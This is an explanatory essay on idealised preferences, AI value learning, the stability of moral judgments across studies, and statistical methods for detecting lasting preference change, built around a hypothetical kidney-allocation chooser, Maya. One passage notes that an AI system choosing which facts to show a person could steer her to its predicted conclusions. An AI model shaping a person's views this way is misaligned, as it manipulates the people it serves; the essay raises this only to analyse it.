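Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want under a much larger idealisation. Part of his definition is about combining different people's wishes, but the rest can apply to one person. The AI would act on what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the person they wish they were. The last condition draws on the person's own ideals, so if Maya wishes she were slower to blame people, the extrapolation should start from a Maya who is. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated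 Volition* entry, Yudkowsky considered his essay on the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, though mainly because he had confused the procedure an AI should start with with a description of a good world to live in.

He also named three ways an extrapolation can fail to give clear guidance. "Spread" means that nobody can predict what the person would end up wanting. "Muddle" means that the extrapolated person contradicts herself. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to the person as she is now. Fred's case has almost none of these, because one sentence about the diamond would change his mind. When any of them is large, a system acting for Maya has good reason to ask her rather than extrapolate.

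### Can one adviser judge every life?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that no adviser could be fully informed in the way these theories require. Suppose Maya wants to know whether to become a surgeon or enter a closed convent. If her adviser only reads descriptions of the two lives, the adviser misses what can be learned only by living them. If the adviser lives one and then the other, she enters the convent with memories of the operating theatre, so her life there isn't the one Maya would lead. She could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but she would then have several verdicts, formed from different points of view, and no neutral way to choose among them.

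Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, reached a similar conclusion by thinking about character. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, illustrates it with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so much between them that she would have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

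Both arguments apply to an adviser who knows everything, and Norlin replies that they don't apply to one who knows everything the person is capable of knowing. In *Against utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the writer Gwern objects that Sobel's argument requires an adviser who never errs, and that no moral theory could meet that requirement. A reader of the post suggests dropping the adviser and studying what tends to change people's desires as they learn more, such as fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy. This is close to Railton's position, since he holds that the facts about Lonnie's body and tastes make the fluids good for him, and that the adviser's verdict only reflects those facts.

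These replies seem good enough for most of what a developer would ask of a model. The kidney task doesn't require anyone to compare two lives that Maya might lead, though that difficulty returns if she asks a system whether to have a child. Another problem with the more modest standard is that someone has to decide which facts Maya should learn, and that decision can affect what she ends up endorsing.

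### The adviser as a stranger

Rosati also argued that a person's good must connect with what the person cares about. An adviser has to empathise with someone's friends to understand how her blunt remarks hurt them. If she lacks that empathy, the advice may not move her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to. Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), made the related point that the limitations an idealised adviser escapes help to shape people's capacity to value things. An adviser who never runs short of time may not understand why Maya minds so much about years on a waiting list.

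Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's motives include her ideals. If Maya wants to become more empathetic, an empathetic adviser appeals to something she already cares about. This answer doesn't apply to someone who has no such wish. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues instead that a person's fully informed self can reasonably want them to want something only if they could rationally come to want it, given what that self could reliably tell them. For a developer, this suggests that if a system claims Maya would endorse something on reflection, it should be able to give her reasons she can follow now.

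The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone should idealise at all. In a passage quoted by another reader of Gwern's post, he points out that it makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a watch with a flat battery would be just as accurate. Similarly, if Maya had her values all along, her answers will reflect them better when she is calm and well informed, but if her endorsement creates the value, it isn't obvious why a calm endorsement should count for more than a tired one.

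A defender can reply that Maya herself thinks her reflective judgment should take priority, since she disowned her choices about drinking without relying on any theory. But then the right amount of idealisation depends on the person, and some people trust their first reactions more than their later arguments. A system that gives such a person's second thoughts priority would be following the developer's view of reflection rather than the person's.

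### Two orders of learning, two stable positions

Railton suggested that a person could in principle become fully informed through a series of small changes in belief. He admitted that this assumes the order of the changes doesn't matter in the end, and called that a big "if".

Children who lose a parent are more likely to suffer from depression later. Advanced kidney disease lowers fertility, so some patients have no children because they are ill. Suppose that Maya knows neither fact and hasn't decided whether parents should have priority.

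If she hears about bereaved children first, she concludes that a kidney should go where its absence would hurt the most people, and she favours parents for their children's sake. When she then hears about fertility, she feels sorry for the childless patients but keeps her principle, because she never treated having children as a credit to the parent. If she hears about fertility first, she concludes that patients should never lose their place in the queue because of illness, and she gives parents no priority. When she then hears about bereaved children, she concludes that those children need more support, but not that their parents should get kidneys sooner.

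Either way, Maya knows both facts, doesn't contradict herself, and would reach the same view if she reconsidered. Yet the two positions lead to different choices. Suppose patient A would gain three more years than patient B, and B has one more child. With weights of 0.1 per year and 0.5 per child, B scores 0.2 higher, but with no weight on children, A scores 0.3 higher.

The difference arises because Maya gives less weight to facts that count against a principle she has already adopted. Suppose she halves their force, and that each fact alone would move her two points, the first towards favouring parents and the second away from it. Starting from zero, she ends at 2 − 1 = +1 if she considers them in that order and at −2 + 1 = −1 in the reverse order. If she gave both facts their full force, she would end at zero in either order.

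People who follow Rawls's procedure are supposed to weigh new considerations against the principles they already hold. It is hard to say how much of this is too much, and so whether the halving is a flaw that an ideal reasoner wouldn't have. Smith faced the same problem with two invented philosophers, Shinger, who becomes a utilitarian, and Shcanlon, who becomes a contractualist. Each examines the other's premises carefully and finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Smith concluded that he couldn't use his 1994 theory to show which of them had gone wrong without assuming what the theory was supposed to prove. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the principles real philosophers endorse can depend on order too.

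Railton allows that A+ may find several sets of wants equally appealing, and says that A's good is then plural. That doesn't quite describe Maya, since each of her two reflective selves has reasons for rejecting the other's position. Finding out that learning things in the opposite order would have led her to the opposite view might make her less confident in both positions, but it wouldn't give her a reason to prefer either. A developer could treat a value as endorsed only if different orders of learning lead to it, and describe everything else as unsettled. But such a system may often have nothing definite to say on the hard questions where people most want help.

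### Learning reasons as well as preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also think that preferences are the wrong thing for a system to treat as basic. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a system that learns only the preferences has missed what produced them. Part of their case concerns a formula that AI researchers often use to infer what people want, called Boltzmann rationality:

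$$P(\text{choose } c) \propto e^{k\,U(c)}$$

Here $U(c)$ is how good the person expects option $c$ to be by their own standards, and $k$ is how reliably they choose the better option. With two options, the log-odds of choosing A are $k\,(U_A - U_B)$, the same form as the Bradley–Terry model. Reversing the signs of both $k$ and $U$ leaves the log-odds unchanged. Maya's record is therefore equally consistent with a woman who wants to help parents and usually succeeds and with one who wants parents to lose and usually chooses wrongly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out the absurd second explanation.

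Maya's choices don't rule out the absurd explanation. Everyone would reject it because of what they know about human beings. Her choices about drinking raise the same problem, but background knowledge helps much less there, since many people value sobriety and many also use shortcuts.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a single utility score assumes a person can rank any two options. Maya may have no way to weigh a child's grief against ten years of a stranger's life, but she still has to choose one on the screen. They would learn such scores only for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another, and they point to models that allow a range of scores or leave some options unranked.

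They think a general assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, rather than target an idealised self or try to satisfy one person's preferences. But a good assistant to Maya would presumably still have to learn what she cares about and why.

### Interviews about what a person attends to

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, built a chatbot that interviews people to learn their reasons. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria for choosing that aren't merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion shows what the person values.

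The participant first picks one of three difficult requests a user might make to an AI system, such as a parent asking how to deal with a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework, and says what the system should consider when it replies. The interviewer, which runs on GPT-4, asks what the participant pays attention to when making such choices. If the participant answers with a slogan or a rule, it asks what good thing the rule is meant to protect. If they get stuck, it asks for a story from their own life, or about someone they admire and what that person would notice. It then checks that the things the participant pays attention to matter to them for their own sake, and drafts a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of those things. The participant can edit the card until they are satisfied.

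The cards are more specific than words like "honesty". One person who values honesty attends to doubts about their own claims, while another attends to whether what they say feels true to themselves. A card might show whether Maya favours parents because of the children's grief or because she thinks raising children deserves a reward. She could make the same choices between patients for either reason, but she would respond differently to the news about fertility.

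Klingefjord and colleagues ran the process with 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants took a median of 15 minutes, 97% arrived at a card, and 89.1% felt well represented by the process. People whose opening messages were strongly ideological felt just as well represented as the others.

Participants also read stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second, for example because the first makes clear what mattered about the second. They used these judgements to combine many people's values, but the definition can also apply to one person. Maya could say whether her new view about parents preserves what mattered to her in the old one.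 Her answers would record her reflection one step at a time, without an adviser who knows everything.

The 89.1% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants judged a process they had just taken part in, and a fluent language model had worded their cards. Many people in the choice blindness experiment defended the opposite of their own answers, and people may accept a well-written account of their values just as easily. GPT-4 also wrote the stories about growing wiser, with instructions to make each change look like a gain. Klingefjord and colleagues say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. Participants said they left with a clearer idea of what was important to them, which could mean the interview uncovered their values or helped form them.

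### Testing what Maya would endorse

A developer who wants to learn the values Maya would endorse on reflection needs much more than her choices. For each answer, it would help to know her reason, how sure she was, and which relevant facts she knew at the time. Maya would also need to reread her old answers and say which ones she now rejects and why. She would need to answer again after learning something new, with a record of the order in which she learned things, and say which of her second thoughts she trusts.

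The easiest check is to ask her whether she approves of a finished profile, but her answer needs something to be compared with. The developer could show her several profiles, including her own and some with one value reversed, without saying which is which. Suppose 89% of people accept their own profile and 60% accept an altered one. Most of the approval would then depend little on whether the profile was right.

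A harder test is to predict a change before it happens. The developer has the system record which of Maya's answers it expects her to revise after learning about fertility and kidney disease, then gives her the facts and a week to think. If she revises four answers out of twenty, a system that predicted no changes would be 80% accurate without having learned anything about how she reflects. The score should therefore measure how well the system identifies those four answers and predicts which way they will move.

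Whoever guides Maya's reflection shouldn't know what the system predicted she would conclude. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction with AI systems helps to construct people's preferences, and that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects a person's agency from one that gets agreement by shaping what the person wants. A system that predicts Maya's conclusions and also chooses which facts and inconsistencies to show her could lead her to the conclusions it predicted.

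Once Maya has learned the two facts in one order, she can't unlearn them and try the other. Researchers could give the facts to different people in different orders, which would show how often order matters, but not where Maya would have ended up. Giving her full information is even less feasible. Loeb (1995), who thinks philosophers should abandon full-information theories, worries that learning enough would take lifetimes, and Railton warns that giving a person the necessary knowledge and abilities could change the interests one wants to measure. A developer can still test a narrower claim, for example that Maya stopped favouring parents after learning certain facts in a certain order, and still stood by that a month later.

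## How stable moral answers are, from days to decades

A month after learning about fertility and kidney disease, Maya might still hold her new view about parents. To judge how much that consistency means, a developer needs to know how often moral answers change over a month anyway. Researchers have tracked people's choices between kidney patients over days and their answers to survey questions over years. The results are hard to compare, partly because each study measures change differently.

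### Ten kidney sessions in two weeks

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* reports two studies in which people chose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had sixty pairs, including six that appeared in every session (twice per session in the second study). The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' sides to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but many dropped out, and the results come from the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

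Three of the six repeated pairs were meant to be easy. In one from the second study, patient A had an elderly dependent, would gain twenty years to the other patient's ten, and could work thirty hours a week while the other could not work at all. People in that study gave their usual answer to the easy pairs at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs, 12% to 14% of answers differed from the person's usual answer. The first study had only one pair that really divided people, and 10% of answers to it differed from the person's usual one. The paper's abstract gives a wider range, 10% to 18%. Some people never changed their answer to a controversial pair, while others split evenly between the two patients. Only five of the 52 people were consistent on all six pairs.

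These figures measure response instability, or how often a person departs from their usual answer, which is lower than the chance that two of their answers disagree. By the repeated-answer formula, someone who departs from their usual answer 14% of the time will give two different answers about 24% of the time. Some people are much steadier than others, which brings the average down, so across the study two answers to the same controversial pair would disagree roughly a fifth of the time. That is close to the 23% Jenke and King found within a single survey. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it suggests that waiting a few days adds little to the inconsistency people show within minutes.

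Carelessness doesn't explain much of the instability. In the second study, average stability was 92% for answers that took at least nine seconds, compared with 93% for all answers. People took longer over their unusual answers, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one of the controversial pairs. In the second study, the researchers also asked people to confirm each choice, and people went back on their choice for fewer than 2% of the repeated pairs, so few of the changes can have been slips that people noticed. On the controversial pairs, answers were less stable when the person's fitted scores for the two patients were closer (a rank correlation of 0.54 between stability and the score difference).

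The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models of the same person would choose the same patient, across every possible pair. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, these models agreed 80% of the time in the second study. Models of two different people agreed 73% of the time. This small gap understates how much more Maya resembles herself than a stranger, because each session model learned from only about sixty choices, while the models used to compare different people learned from all of a person's sessions. The session models therefore contain more random error, which lowers a person's agreement with herself.

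For a benchmark, the researchers simulated participants who always followed a fixed list of rules. Models fitted to their separate sessions agreed 89% of the time. Inconsistency on close calls could explain at least part of the gap between 80% and 89%, which the researchers take as evidence that real people change how they decide from session to session. If Maya kept the same weights throughout but was inconsistent on close calls, her session models would also agree less than 89% of the time. A better benchmark would be a simulated participant with fixed weights and a realistic amount of noise.

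### Four patterns among 404 people

The later study by Keswani and colleagues was much larger. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and only 132 completed all five, so the results describe people conscientious enough to keep coming back. Sessions were about two days apart, and even those who completed all five usually finished in eight or nine days.

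Six pairs appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the next two, each patient had two features in their favour and the other four were equal. One of these compared an obese, childless patient who didn't drink and had no convictions with a parent of three, of normal weight, who drank a little and had two convictions for violent crime. In the last two pairs, each patient had four features in their favour. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the pairs and was higher for those with more trade-offs.

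Those instability figures can't exceed 50%, because a person's usual answer is whichever one they gave more often. With few repetitions, even random answers look fairly stable. Someone who tossed a coin every time would average about 34% instability after six showings, as in three sessions, and 38% after ten. For someone who attended three sessions, an instability of 20% is therefore more than halfway to the coin-tosser's average.

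People were less consistent when a pair was a close call for them, and when they considered more features. Keswani and colleagues conclude that instability isn't just random noise. The finding about close calls doesn't support this, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts less consistency on close calls even for someone whose weights never change.

To see whether people's priorities changed too, the researchers fitted a choice model to each session and compared its predictions with those from the person's other sessions, on 10,000 random pairs. They corrected for agreement that would happen by chance:

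$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models choose the same patient, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would do so by chance. If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12, so the length of the gap accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation in how well a person's models agree.

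The researchers then divided people at the median on each measure, which gave four groups.

| People | Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | More stable | More stable | Used few features from the start and relied increasingly on the most important one |
| 49 | More stable | Less stable | Started with more features, then narrowed down in the same way |
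| 55 | Less stable | More stable | Kept using many features, with little change |
| 153 | Less stable | Less stable | Used the most features and kept changing their relative importance |

They measured how widely people spread their attention with a quantity called entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k w_k \ln w_k$$

where $w_k$ is feature $k$'s share of the influence on the fitted model's predictions. Someone who looked only at life-years would score 0, and someone who gave all eight features equal influence would score ln 8, or about 2.1. Entropy fell over the sessions among the 147 people who were stable on both measures and the 49 whose answers were stable but whose models weren't. They may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, or they may have been working out what mattered to them. Their choices would look the same in either case.

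People with stable answers were no better at describing what drove their choices. When participants scored the importance of each feature at the end of the study, the scores from people with stable answers were further from the weights fitted to their choices, probably because they said they cared about features that hardly affected those choices. The difference was only borderline significant, and it didn't appear when people ranked the features instead.

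The researchers added up the changes in each person's feature importances from one session to the next, and the total rose steeply among the 153 least stable people. But a running total can't fall, and it will rise for anyone whose estimates vary at all, as estimates from sixty choices are bound to. The informative result is the size of the total, which was high in this group. The model stability score is also a running total. As defined, it adds one term for each consecutive pair of sessions, which favours people who attended more sessions, so some people may be in the less stable groups partly because they came only three times.

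People whose answers were less stable were also harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on 80% of each person's choices and tested it on the rest, the error rate was 0.16 higher for the 153 least stable people than for the 147 most stable. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since no model can predict which option an inconsistent person will choose when the decision is close.

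Another of their tests gives better evidence of change. They trained a model on one session and checked whether it made more errors the later the questions were asked. If Maya's weights were fixed and her inconsistency purely random, the model should do as well on the eighth day as on the third. For the least stable group, errors increased significantly over time when the model was trained on the first, third or fourth session. For the second session, the increase narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

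The error rate rose only slightly. A regression in the paper's appendix implies that, for someone in the least stable group, a model trained on the first session would be wrong about 27% of the time at the tenth question after that session and 31% at the 240th. For the most stable group, the figures are about 15% and 17%. People's choices seemed to change over the week, but tiredness could explain that just as well as new priorities.

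The participants in both kidney studies were members of the general public making hypothetical choices. Transplant doctors, or patients waiting for a kidney, might be more or less consistent.

### Dilemmas and questionnaires

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which someone could save several people by causing one person's death. Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", then rated the same actions again six to eight days later.

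On average, 14% of people crossed from one side of the scale to the other. The figure ranged from 8%, for a dilemma about a surgeon who could kill a patient to transplant his organs, to 20%, for one about a visitor to a chemical plant who could redirect poisonous gas from five workers towards one. People who crossed moved by 3.6 points on average, more than half the length of the scale, so most of them didn't just move slightly across the undecided midpoint. Just over half of the participants crossed at least once, usually on only one or two dilemmas. The 14% is the share of people whose two answers were on opposite sides, so it should be compared with the roughly one-fifth figure for controversial kidney pairs rather than with the 12% to 14% instability.

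These people might have had good reasons to change their minds, so the researchers invited them back for a third round a week later, and 241 gave usable answers. The odds of changing sides between the second and third rounds were about five times as high for people who had already changed sides once as for those who hadn't, whereas people who had changed for a lasting reason should have stayed on their new side. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. People don't always know why they changed their answers, but both results suggest that most reversals weren't considered changes of mind.

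Psychologists more often report stability as a correlation between people's scores on two occasions. This measures rank-order stability, or whether people keep their positions relative to one another, and it can miss changes in a person's own level. If three people rate an act 1, 3 and 5, and later rate it 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though all three have changed their ratings. A correlation can also be relatively low when most people's answers stay the same. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, the surgeon dilemma had the steadiest answers, with 70% of people giving exactly the same rating both times, yet its correlation of 0.61 was the second lowest of the six. This is probably because nearly everyone condemned the killing, and such agreement can lower a correlation just as it can lower a question's reliability.

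The average correlation for the six dilemmas was 0.66. Helzer and colleagues found the same figure in 2017 when they asked people about five dilemmas at least eight days apart, but they correlated each person's average answer over all five. Averaging should remove some of the noise, so the correlation for single dilemmas in their study was probably below 0.66.

Answers to questionnaires about general moral principles aren't much more stable. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong report two sets of retest correlations for it, one from 2011 that ranged from 0.68 for fairness to 0.82 for purity, and one from 2019 that ranged from 0.46 for fairness to 0.75 for purity. They also cite correlations of 0.44 and 0.72 for two older measures of moral reasoning. The studies used different rating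 scales, and some retested people after more than a week, so small differences between the correlations don't mean much.

Rehren's (2020) master's project, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, more directly compared the stability of people's judgments about dilemmas with that of their responses to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and to another questionnaire, which treats morality as a form of cooperation. Rehren found that all were about equally stable on three different measures. A developer therefore shouldn't expect to avoid the noise in Maya's choices by asking about her principles instead.

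### Four years of survey answers

A change that lasts for two weeks may still disappear by the following year. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) looked for longer-lasting changes in the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of American adults between 2006 and 2014, each group three times over four years. The paper examined 183 items on subjects such as abortion, gender roles, politics and religious practice.

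They compared two accounts of how people change. On the first, which they call active updating, a person's answer starts from their previous answer and moves with new experience:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + v_t$$

On the other, the person has a settled position $U$, and each answer departs from it only temporarily:

$$y_t = U + v_t$$

Suppose someone answers 2 in the first interview and 4 in the second. If she is updating, the best guess for the third is 4, because she has moved. If she is settled, the best guess is 3, the average of two equally good clues to her position. Heise's method also uses three interviews, but it assumes updating from the start. Kiley and Vaisey used an equation that allows for both:

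$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \beta\,[\varphi\, y_2 + (1-\varphi)\, y_1]$$

The weight $\varphi$ should be 0.5 if people's views are settled and rise towards 1 if people update them. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and $\alpha$ is a constant.

Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of updating for about 40% of the items. For most items $\varphi$ was between 0.5 and 0.6. One of the higher values, 0.62, was for whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered this question in all three interviews, 257 changed their answer between the first and second. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of the 257 would have repeated their new answer in the third interview by chance. In fact 147 did, about 18 more than expected, and Kiley and Vaisey conclude that less than 1% of the sample changed in a lasting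 way. This estimate is slightly too low because it counts some lasting changes as chance repeats. About 37 people would need to have made lasting changes to produce the 147, which is still only 1.6% of the sample.

The exceptions included all six items about gay rights, which showed lasting change in a period when the leaders of the Democratic Party came out in favour of same-sex marriage. Party affiliation, which people maintain partly through public commitments, also showed lasting change. On 22 items, the amount of updating varied with age, and for most of these the change was concentrated among the young. For instance, people over 30 showed no updating on whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die. Some of the items closest to personal values also showed a little updating, including the morality of premarital sex and whether children should learn to obey or to think for themselves.

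The method can overlook some kinds of change. If everyone becomes more tolerant by the same amount, their rank order stays the same and the shift changes $\alpha$ but not $\varphi$. Errors in the answers push $\varphi$ towards 0.5. So does frequent change, because someone who really changes her mind from one interview to the next looks like someone with a fixed position whose answers are very noisy.

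A follow-up paper, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), fitted statistical models to all three answers instead of only predicting the third. It treated each item in each group of respondents as a separate case, for a total of 536. The settled account fitted better in 71% of cases and the updating account in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three items showed updating in every group that answered them: reading a newspaper, going to a bar, and having a gun at home. Having a gun at home is a useful check on the method because a gun that someone has bought will normally still be there at the next interview, so the method should detect a lasting change.

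Vaisey and Kiley stress that a person's position can be settled even when their answers vary. Maya could answer differently in every interview and still count as settled, as long as her answers kept returning to the same average. Someone who answered at random would count as settled too. The surveys are therefore good evidence that a change in one answer usually won't last, but weaker evidence that people have firm values behind their answers.

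### Change over decades

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. A society can change this much even if hardly any adults change their minds, because older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Kiley and Vaisey think much cultural change happens this way. If they're right, a developer shouldn't assume that Maya's values will change as quickly as her country's.

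Adults may still change more over a lifetime than a four-year survey can detect. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, notes that the findings of stability come from short panels, while studies using longer ones have found that attitudes and values change after major life transitions. Lersch uses six long-running panels to develop an account in which early experience has lasting effects but later change remains possible. Few people have a first child or lose a parent in any four-year period, so lasting changes after such events could be large for those people and still barely affect the average.

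Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions because they asked whether people change rather than how much. It proposes measuring what share of the lasting variation in people's answers comes from change within individuals. For a model of one person, knowing how much they change is more useful than knowing whether they change, because a tiny but permanent shift in the weight Maya gives to children would hardly affect her choices.

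Large surveys can't measure that weight, because their questions cover general issues. Someone may believe for forty years that parents deserve special consideration, while gradually changing her mind about how many years of a stranger's life that consideration is worth. The kidney studies measure such trade-offs but end too soon to detect gradual change.

Suppose Maya's weight on children falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.1 over ten years. In two weeks it falls by about 0.0015. If one patient in a typical pair has two more children than the other, and Maya picks the one she favours 80% of the time, the weight estimated from even 300 choices would have a standard error of about 0.07, nearly fifty times the change. After four years the weight would have fallen by 0.16, which might be just detectable if she repeated all 300 choices.

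Maya's sixth session comes after one year and has only sixty choices, so the standard error is about 0.16. By then, the gradual decline would have lowered her weight by 0.04, far too little to notice. If the estimate has dropped from 0.5 to almost nothing, either she changed her mind much faster than that or something about that session was unusual.

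## Telling a lasting change from noise

If Maya's sixth session suggests that she gives children almost no weight, the developer has to decide how far to move the estimate. Relying on the first five sessions will misrepresent her if she has changed her mind, but so will following the sixth if she was only tired that day. The developer needs grounds for thinking the change is real before deciding whether the system should follow it.

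### Giving recent answers more weight

The simplest approach is to give answers less weight as they age. Suppose an answer loses half its weight every six months. Maya's 300 answers from a year ago then count as 75, and her 60 new ones supply 44% of the evidence instead of 17%. This makes the estimate noisier. If nothing about her has changed, the result is about as reliable as a fit to 231 equally weighted answers, although she has given 360. A sliding window applies the same idea more crudely, by dropping every answer older than a certain age.

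Recency weighting assumes that old answers go out of date at a fixed rate that is the same for every feature. The estimate lags behind a real change if the developer sets this rate too low, and jumps after every unusual session if the rate is too high. Some lag is unavoidable, because the system can detect a change only from answers given after it. In *PREFER* (2026), a system for writing personalised review summaries updated its estimates after each round of feedback, while a simulated user's interest moved steadily from one aspect of the reviews to another. The estimates lagged behind this shift, and one of the two versions tested recovered poorly.

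Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, built recency weighting into the fine-tuning of a language model. They multiplied each past comparison's influence by a discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for every time step since it was made. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, a value they often used, a comparison loses half its influence in about fourteen steps. In one experiment, one automated scorer labelled the early examples and another, with different preferences, labelled the later ones. When the switch came late and the scorers disagreed on most labels, recency weighting beat ordinary training by as much as 20%. When there was no switch, the two training methods did equally well.

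In another experiment, opinions moved gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The researchers also tried dating each example so that the language model could learn which ones were out of date, but this barely helped. So dating the entries in Maya's record may not be enough, though the researchers tested only a version of Llama 2, a small model from 2023.

Nobody actually changed their mind in these experiments, and the researchers knew more about the changes than a developer would. Their theory assumes a known limit $B$ on how far the weights can drift in total, and sets the discount from it:

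$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B}{dT}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features and $T$ the number of time steps. More drift calls for faster forgetting. On one dataset, the researchers set the discount using the date of the switch, which they had chosen themselves. A developer who knew how far Maya's weights could drift, or when they had changed, would already have solved much of the problem.

### Letting the weights drift

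A Kalman filter makes the assumption about drift explicit. It treats Maya's weight on children as a random walk, a quantity that moves by a small random amount between sessions, and treats each session as a noisy reading of it. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, give the equations:

$$\alpha = \frac{w+v}{w+v+s}, \qquad m_{\text{new}} = m + \alpha\,(o-m), \qquad w_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)(w+v)$$

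The current estimate is $m$, with variance $w$. The new session alone gives an estimate of $o$, with variance $s$. Drift adds variance $v$ between sessions. The learning rate $\alpha$ is the fraction of the distance from $m$ to $o$ that the filter moves the estimate.

Suppose the estimate of Maya's weight on children is 1.0, with a variance of 0.04. A new session gives an estimate of 0.4, with a variance of 0.09. That is a standard error of 0.3, roughly what sixty choices give when the patients in a typical pair differ by one child. If drift between sessions adds 0.05 to the variance of the earlier estimate, the learning rate is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5, and the estimate moves to 0.7. If drift adds only 0.005, the learning rate is 0.045 / 0.135, or a third, and the estimate moves to 0.8.

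The assumption has an even bigger effect on how much Maya seems to have changed. The gap of 0.6 could come from noise in the new session, error in the earlier estimate, or real change, and the filter in effect divides the gap among these three sources in proportion to their variances.

| Source of the gap | Drift variance 0.05 | Drift variance 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the new session | 0.30 | 0.40 |
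| Error in the earlier estimate | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Real change in Maya's weight | 0.17 | 0.02 |

A developer who assumes the larger drift will conclude that Maya's weight on children has fallen by about a fifth, from 0.87 to 0.70. Under the smaller drift, the same sixty answers indicate almost no change, and most of the estimate's fall to 0.8 corrects an earlier estimate that was probably too high. The session provides little evidence for choosing between the two assumptions, since a result of 0.4 is only about 1.2 times as likely under the larger drift as under the smaller.

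Later sessions give better evidence of whether a change is lasting. If two further sessions also suggest 0.4, the estimates fall to 0.47 with the larger drift and 0.62 with the smaller. Both developers then report a substantial drop, but the one using the larger drift reports it sooner. If the next session suggests 1.0 again, both estimates return to about 0.85.

With enough sessions, the developer can estimate the drift instead of assuming it. Piray and Daw point out that drift and noise both spread the readings out, but drift makes neighbouring readings more alike while noise makes them less alike. If the readings of Maya's weight over five sessions are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, they look like drift. The same numbers in the order 0.6, 1.0, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 look like noise.

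Five sessions are far too few to rely on this, and real estimates are rarely so tidy. *Noise-induced hearing loss delays auditory learning* fitted such a model to 94,871 choices that animals made over 449 sessions. The model's weights followed a random walk, and the study estimated the size of the steps from the data, allowing one size within sessions and another between them. It also gave each animal a weight for favouring one side and another for the influence of its previous choice, so that changes in these habits wouldn't be mistaken for changes in its response to the sound. A model of Maya could do the same for a habit of picking the patient on the left.

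A learner with no model of noise attributes surprising results to change, so it updates faster as its readings become noisier, when it should update more slowly. *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* found the opposite error in simulated learners with no model of change, which updated more slowly as real changes became larger. Ordinary fitting treats all of Maya's answers alike, so it also has no model of change.

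The random walk may also be the wrong model. It is what Kiley and Vaisey called active updating, but most answers in their surveys returned to a settled position. A random walk also drifts further the longer it runs. If drift adds 0.005 in the two days between Maya's early sessions, it adds about 0.9 in a year, and a single session of 0.4 after that year would take the estimate from 1.0 to 0.45. A filter that pulls the weight back towards its long-run average would avoid this, but it would respond more slowly to a real change of mind.

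### Testing for a sudden break

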